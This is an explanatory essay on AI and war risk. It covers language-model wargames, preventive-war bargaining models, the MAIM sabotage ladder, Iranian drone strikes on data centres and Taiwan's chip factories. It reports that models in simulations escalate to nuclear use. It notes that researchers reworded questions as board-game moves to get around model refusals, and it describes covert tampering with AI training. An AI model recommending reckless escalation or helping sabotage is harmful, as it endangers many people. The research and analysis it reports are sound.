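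The stakes in these games are also invented, so a model may treat the exercise as a puzzle to win. Touchent presented the nuclear launch as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. A real official who asked directly might also get a refusal, but could reword the question.

The developers have since released newer models, which could be more or less cautious. Lamparth and colleagues' results give reason not to assume that more capable models will act more like human experts.

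Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, make the more basic objection that wargames exist to study how people decide under pressure, and a game between models provides data only about models. Even some researchers who run such games agree. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) states that it does not aim to show that models behave like human leaders or states. Payne is more hopeful and thinks simulations could help explore real crises once researchers know where models reason differently from people.

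Panda and Reddie also offer a plausible reason why models escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Private doubts rarely appear in the texts used to train models. There is also much less writing about accepting defeat, which might help explain why Payne's models never conceded anything.

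If they are right, the experiments are a poor guide to how Chinese or American leaders would behave. The experiments are still useful for judging the advice those leaders might get from language models, because they measure the models' own behaviour.

### Would a leader follow the advice?

No government is known to let a language model decide whether to go to war. AI Frontiers argues that none will, because leaders are too confident in their own judgement to hand over the most important decision of their lives or to follow a machine they disagree with. It concludes that AI will not start a nuclear war. AI Frontiers also raises the same concerns as Horowitz about scarce training data and enemy deception. A study of more than 9,000 AI projects for which the Chinese military had invited proposals found none about nuclear decisions, though the list would not include secret projects. By Jensen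 and colleagues' count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised some form of human control.

This is convincing about who will give the order, but less so about advice. Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already help shape what human strategists discuss (Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026)). A president who would never consult a chatbot might still choose from options that a staff officer had drafted with one. Rivera and colleagues also warn that automation bias could in effect leave the model in charge.

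Relying on such advice in a hurry is worrying because, according to AI Frontiers, leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear and usually need hours of discussion to discard the bad ones. During the Cuban missile crisis, many of the most dangerous American proposals came in the first days, and officials later dropped them. Manoeuvrable hypersonic missiles, which are harder to detect early, could cut the time for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Leaders might then have no time to discard a bad first idea that came from a model.

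This danger depends on how often leaders follow a model's advice, as well as on how often the advice is bad. Suppose a model recommends an unwise nuclear threat in 20 per cent of severe crises. If a leader would follow that advice 1 per cent of the time with a day to think, and 10 per cent of the time with ten minutes, the model adds an unwise threat in 0.2 per cent of slow crises and 2 per cent of fast ones. The experiments provide rough evidence only for how often models recommend such threats. None of them tested whether people follow a model's advice, or whether they follow it more often when short of time.

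A model could also restrain a hurried leader. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* suggests that future treaties might give an AI system the power to object to an escalation but never to start one. Elbaum and Panter's results suggest that simple instructions could make such a system fairly cautious. It would also have to be much more consistent than the models in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, or it might drop its objection when asked again.

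## War over the lead in AI

A state can also start a war even when it has accurate information and plenty of time to think. If its leaders expect a rival's AI to leave them permanently weaker, they may start a preventive war while they still have a good chance of winning. A pre-emptive strike, by contrast, responds to an attack that seems imminent. Preventive war may explain some of the wars in Allison's power transitions.

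### Why a promise may not be enough

Overconfidence can stop two states from agreeing on a settlement both would prefer to war. So can the fact that nobody can force a rising state to keep its side of a deal once it has become stronger. The political scientist James Fearon described this obstacle, known as a commitment problem, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1, and a war would do 0.1 worth of damage to each. One state is declining and would win a war today with probability 0.6, but in a few years its chance will be only 0.3. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to it.

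After the shift, the rising state would win a war with probability 0.7, so it could get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 by fighting. It won't settle for less, whatever it promised earlier, which leaves at most 0.4 for the declining state. The declining state can get 0.5 by attacking now, so it attacks. Both states would have preferred a permanent split of 0.6 to 0.4 in the declining state's favour, but no one could enforce it.

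In this example, war breaks out whenever:

fall in the declining state's chance of winning > total cost of war to both sides

Here the fall is 0.3, which is larger than the total loss from fighting, 0.2. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derived a general version, in which war follows if power shifts in one step by more than the two sides would together lose by fighting.

Fearon argues that a declining state may choose war even if it does not fear an attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. Before the First World War, for example, German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Still, German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down in 1914, so Fearon concludes that their fear made them more willing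 to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

The example assumes that only the division after the shift matters, but the rising state could let the declining state have the whole prize until then. If that period accounts for a sixth of the prize's total value, the declining state gets 1/6 + 5/6 × 0.4 = 0.5, as much as it would get by fighting. For leaders who look 30 years ahead and weigh every year equally, a sixth is five years, so a deal is possible only if the shift takes at least that long.

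The example also assumes that a victory settles the dispute for good, that the rising state can't share or limit its new strength, and that the losses from war are small compared with the prize. If war caused each side losses of 0.4, the total would be 0.8, and a chance of winning that starts at 0.6 can't fall by that much.

### Could AI shift power that fast?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, describes how a lead in AI might give a country a decisive advantage. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies made overall progress only ten times faster, they would fit a decade of AI development into a year. The result could be superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Its owner might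 then invent ways to locate all of a rival's missile submarines or shut down its infrastructure. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post that applies Fearon's theory to AI, puts the chance at more than 50 per cent that a country would gain a decisive advantage if it alone had superintelligence.

Fearon himself disagrees, arguing in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AI will not free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A disarming strike would need thousands of steps to go right, and nobody could test it first. A threatened state could also hide bombs in its rival's territory or keep missile submarines in a large lake. North Korea's nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade despite its tiny economy, so Fearon argues that even enormous economic growth from AI would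 not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. However quickly software designs new weapons, building factories and training soldiers takes time.

This objection is strong because it concerns the damage from war as well as the shift in power. Suppose an attack on a rival's AI project has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a nuclear war, in which each side would lose ten times the value of the prize. The expected loss is then half the prize for each side, or the whole prize in total, so no shift in power could outweigh it. But leaders who think that losing the AI race means losing their country would reject those numbers, because they value the prize about as highly as anything a nuclear war could destroy.

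Leaders' beliefs about AI may therefore matter more than its actual capabilities. Burdette and Demelash's RAND paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, as summarized in the newsletter Import AI (2025), found that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AI to change the balance of power quickly and give whoever develops it first a lasting advantage. This creates a dilemma, according to the newsletter, because officials need to understand powerful AI, but convincing them of its importance could make war more likely.

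The early nuclear age provides some reassurance. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It attacked neither country, although both were about to gain the most powerful weapon in history.

### Would the rival see it coming?

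A state has no reason to fight over a shift in power that it doesn't expect. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that China will watch American AI closely and that US projects probably can't keep their technical progress secret. But it adds that influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If Chinese leaders share that doubt, they may see no reason to attack until it is too late.

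Leaders would also have to be fairly sure that the shift in power was coming before they attacked. In the example, suppose the shift happens with probability q. The rising state can then credibly offer 0.4 if it happens and 0.7 if it doesn't, which averages 0.7 − 0.3q. Fighting now is worth 0.5, so the declining state attacks only if q is above two thirds. Few governments are likely to be that confident about a technology nobody has built yet.

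But better information can also make war less likely. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that if a rival can watch a military build-up from the start, its threat to attack deters the state from beginning one, according to Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*. In their account, war requires uncertainty, because only then does a state think it might get away with building in secret.

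Rivals can see only part of each other's AI development, which may be more dangerous than seeing all of it or none. Satellites can show how large a data centre is, but not which programs run inside it. China could see an enormous new complex in Texas without knowing whether it was training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish summary of one of its analyses, notes that this uncertainty might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over an unclear danger.

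### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think that the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If a state tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project, so no state has much reason to try. They think this already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Their ladder of possible attacks has five steps:

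1. Espionage, such as reading an AI company's internal messages.
2. Covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders tamper with training so that the finished model works badly.
3. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
4. Physical attacks on data centres or their power plants.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the first three steps to be enough and call physical attacks "likely unnecessary". They also argue that a state could not protect its project by building the data centre underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and spies and hackers could still get in. To keep the system stable, they recommend that states make the steps clear to each other, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections.

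In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford breaks the argument into four claims, the first being that superintelligence leads to world domination. If each claim independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be only 41 per cent.

MAIM also lacks a clear threshold. There is no agreed way to tell a dangerous AI project from an ordinary one, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that defining the thresholds is among the hardest problems. In Kreps and colleagues' volume, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage sees a critical difference between threatening force against a state that breaks well-defined safety standards and striking pre-emptively when no such standards exist.

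Covert sabotage also works poorly as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in how often training fails for ordinary reasons, because such failures hide an attack. But a government that can't tell sabotage from a software bug won't learn to fear sabotage. It might also miscalculate, blaming a rival for a real bug and retaliating.

Better security could make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals would be left with only the threat of missiles, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. A company that protects its models from theft would then also be removing rivals' less dangerous options.

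Other critics would rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare to withstand a rival's AI rather than try to win the race or slow it down. A state that can survive coming second has less reason to attack the leader. In the example, preparations that halved the fall in the trailing state's chance of winning, from 0.3 to 0.15, would be enough to prevent war.

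### Data centres under fire in the Gulf

States have now attacked data centres in a war. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones directly struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third in Bahrain (Fortune, *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026). The resulting outages affected banking and payments (Kahn, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026). The Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*).

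Iran attacked again after a ceasefire collapsed in July. Its Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, but CNBC could not verify the claim at the time (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). Satellite images later supported the claim of a strike, according to The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims*.

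Iran's strikes on Amazon facilities in Bahrain and the UAE were not preventive attacks, because the war had already begun. Iran said it attacked them because Amazon's platform supported the US military's use of AI. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes the strikes as part of a wider strategy to cause economic pain, which also included strikes on refineries and tourist attractions. Neither motive was to stop an American lead in AI. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the US military runs an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud but has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its work.

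Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres show that cheap drones can put a data centre out of use for good. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in September Amazon said it could not restore its Bahrain facilities or recover the data in one of its three UAE zones. But Amazon also planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026, so the attacks hardly stopped it from building more.

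An attack on a frontier AI project would also probably gain only a delay, because a company can keep copies of its model in several places and its researchers would still know how they built it. Suppose a state gets 0.5 of the prize's yearly value while the balance of power holds and 0.3 after its rival pulls ahead. Over 30 years, a two-year delay is worth 0.2 × 2/30, or about 0.013 of the prize's total value, far less than the 0.1 the state would lose by going to war. The delay would have to last 15 years to make up for that loss, unless the attacker used the time to catch up.

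### Copying and sharing

China could also try to catch up instead of attacking. Chinese companies already build capable models, and a spy who can sabotage an American model may be able to steal it instead. If China could match each American advance within a year, the shift in power would last only a year, which is too short to justify a war. But a stolen model is much less useful without enough chips to run it, and the leading company may have a better one six months later.

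The leading state could also share some of its strength. Fearon points out that a rising state may gain from giving up some of its new power, since this can prevent an attack. For this reason, states that took territory in 19th-century Europe sometimes let their rivals make gains too. Today the United States could sell China advanced chips or give it access to leading models. This would be hard to defend in Washington, because the chips would make China a stronger opponent if war came anyway.

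*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* suggests that countries might make their promises credible with lie detection for leaders who sign treaties, or with AI that refuses to help its own country dominate others. The second idea addresses the commitment problem directly, because the AI that gives a country its new power would also limit how the country could use it. But China would need to verify that the AI would really refuse, and that American engineers could not train the refusal away a month later.

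Ordinary arms control is difficult for similar reasons. In Kreps and colleagues' volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe note that civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to see a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military systems recognisably different from civilian ones. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race using game theory and finds that shared risks, such as misuse or loss of control, could also create conditions for cooperation. A government that fears losing control of its own AI has a reason to slow down even if it does not trust its rivals.

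### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan is central to the production of AI chips, so an attack there could affect the AI race even if no American data centre were damaged. China might attack to use the chip factories itself or to deny their chips to the United States. To use the factories, it would have to capture them intact, keep the engineers and go on importing machines and materials from countries that might have joined the other side. Denying the chips to the United States would only require stopping shipments, which a blockade could do.

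The factories also give China a reason to avoid war, because a war would damage its economy and could cut off chips that its companies need. This deters China more from trying to capture the factories than from trying to deny them to the United States. If China expected to lose access to the best chips anyway, it would have less to lose from a blockade.

Even a successful blockade would work slowly, because the chips already in American data centres would keep running. If the United States expected to double its stock of AI chips within a year, losing all new supply would leave it with half the planned total, which is the same number it started with. A blockade could slow a project that needed years of growth, but it would probably come too late to stop one that was months from success.

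Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making advanced chips in the United States, partly to avoid depending on Taiwan. In the long run, this would weaken China's motive to cut off the supply of chips. But it could make Washington less willing to defend the island, and Chinese leaders might see a reason to act before the new factories opened.

The factories also make a compromise over Taiwan harder. Fearon describes a separate commitment problem over territory that is itself a source of power. In 1939, Finland refused to cede tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it feared Stalin would use them to demand more. A deal that gave China control of Taiwan's chips could strengthen it in later disputes. But China claimed Taiwan long before anyone made AI chips there, so the factories are at most an additional reason for war.

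### The survey on AI and world order

The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed foreign policy experts on AI and world order between April and June 2026. Brandt and Segal report 362 responses in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. The experts thought the risks of military AI, including rushed decisions and loss of control over autonomous systems, made great-power conflict more likely. Their answer is reported in the text without a percentage, so only the direction of opinion is clear. About a third of the respondents stopped before reaching the question. Of those who gave a location, 84 per cent were in North America.

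The result provides little evidence about preventive war. CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, covered AI in military systems by 2035, not the race to build the best AI. The four sources of escalation risk that experts were asked to rank did not include a deliberate attack on a rival's AI project.

Of the respondents, 54 per cent expected that dozens of states and other groups could build the most advanced AI systems by 2035, while 46 per cent expected that only two or three could. If the majority is right, no country will keep a monopoly for long, and the main reason for a preventive attack disappears. But few respondents chose the middle of the scale, and their answers varied with age. Only 32 per cent of those aged 65 or older expected just two or three, compared with 61 per cent of those aged 35 to 49.

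A war might not end the race. Fifty-three per cent of the experts said a US-China conflict would concentrate AI capabilities further. Brandt and Segal suggest that both governments might invest more and guard their advances more closely.

### If progress is very fast

Some forecasters expect the crucial advances very soon. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Brundage forecast in 2025 that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027.

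Such forecasts strengthen the case for preventive war if military power shifts just as quickly. If the shift is only one year away, the declining state would get a total of about 0.42 over 30 years even if the rising state conceded the whole prize for that first year, less than the 0.5 it expects from fighting. Governments would also have little time to negotiate inspections or build up their defences.

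Rapid progress in AI also creates problems for an attacker. An invasion of Taiwan takes long preparation, and a blockade might not affect the supply of working chips soon enough. That leaves cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, which a government would have to order quickly and on uncertain evidence.

Military power may also shift more slowly than AI research advances. If AI replaced the best researchers in 2027 but the new weapons took until 2035 to build and deploy, the two sides would have about eight years to bargain, more than the five needed in the example.
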